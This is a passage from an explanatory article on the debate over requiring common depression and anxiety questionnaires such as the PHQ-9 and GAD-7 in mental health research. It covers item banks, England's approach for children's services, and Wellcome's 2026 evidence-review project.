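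Researchers can add other scales, which partly answers the complaint about narrowness. Patalay and Fried had anticipated this reply and thought it inadequate, because large surveys often have space for only a few questions and long questionnaires burden people who are unwell. If a survey has room for ten questions on depression, requiring the nine-question PHQ-9 leaves room for one other question. Adding a second scale is much easier in a well-funded clinical trial, so the supporters have the better argument there.

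Krause and colleagues, who had all taken part in common-measure projects, describe the recommended scales as "good enough" and not as a gold standard. They think starting with imperfect scales gets researchers sharing data and learning what needs to change. Researchers left to choose their own scales haven't reliably picked well-tested ones either. Only six studies had examined how well the most widely used symptom scale in trials for depressed adolescents measures depression in that group, and none had checked whether its questions cover the right content.

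They also recognize that under their own plan, researchers can't correct the faults in a fixed questionnaire without making new scores incomparable with old ones. They propose moving to item banks, which are large pools of questions placed on one common scale, so that different selections of questions give comparable scores. In 2017, an international working group had proposed something similar in *Standardization of health outcomes assessment for depression and anxiety*, which included a statistical method for comparing scores from different instruments.

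England's health service has tried another way to avoid choosing one questionnaire for children. Dalzell, who works for an organisation that helps children's services measure outcomes, describes a national count of young people who show measurable improvement on any of several approved scales. Services keep the scale that suits their patients, but a service with a more sensitive scale could report more improvement for the same care. Dalzell adds that young people often seek help with things such as relationships or understanding themselves, which a symptom scale may not capture at all.

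### Testing the chosen scales

Researchers are still studying how well the four scales work in different groups. In *Psychometric Properties of the Nine‐Item Personal Health Questionnaire*, Dagnan, Saunders and colleagues (2025) examined answers from people with intellectual disabilities, including 128 who had completed the PHQ-9. English mental health services already used the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 widely, but nobody had established how well these scales worked for this group.

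Wellcome has since commissioned the kind of evidence that Patalay and Fried wanted before any measure was required. In *Building the Field with Harmonized and Context-Sensitive Measurement in Mental Health*, Krause, Gosling and colleagues (2026) describe a project to review the research on all four measures and keep the reviews up to date. A free website will let users look up how valid, reliable and acceptable each scale is for a particular population or setting. Krause and colleagues call the four measures a "pragmatic starting point" and say the aim is not to privilege particular scales. Patalay and Fried had asked funders to give a similar warning.

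The July 2026 abstract describes plans and has no findings yet, so it can't show whether the funders chose well. It estimates that researchers use more than 4,200 outcome measures and that fewer than half of depression studies report results that others can combine, which strengthens the case for some kind of coordination. If the reviews find that one of the four works badly for some groups, funders will have to decide whether a better scale is worth making new results harder to compare with the data collected since 2020.
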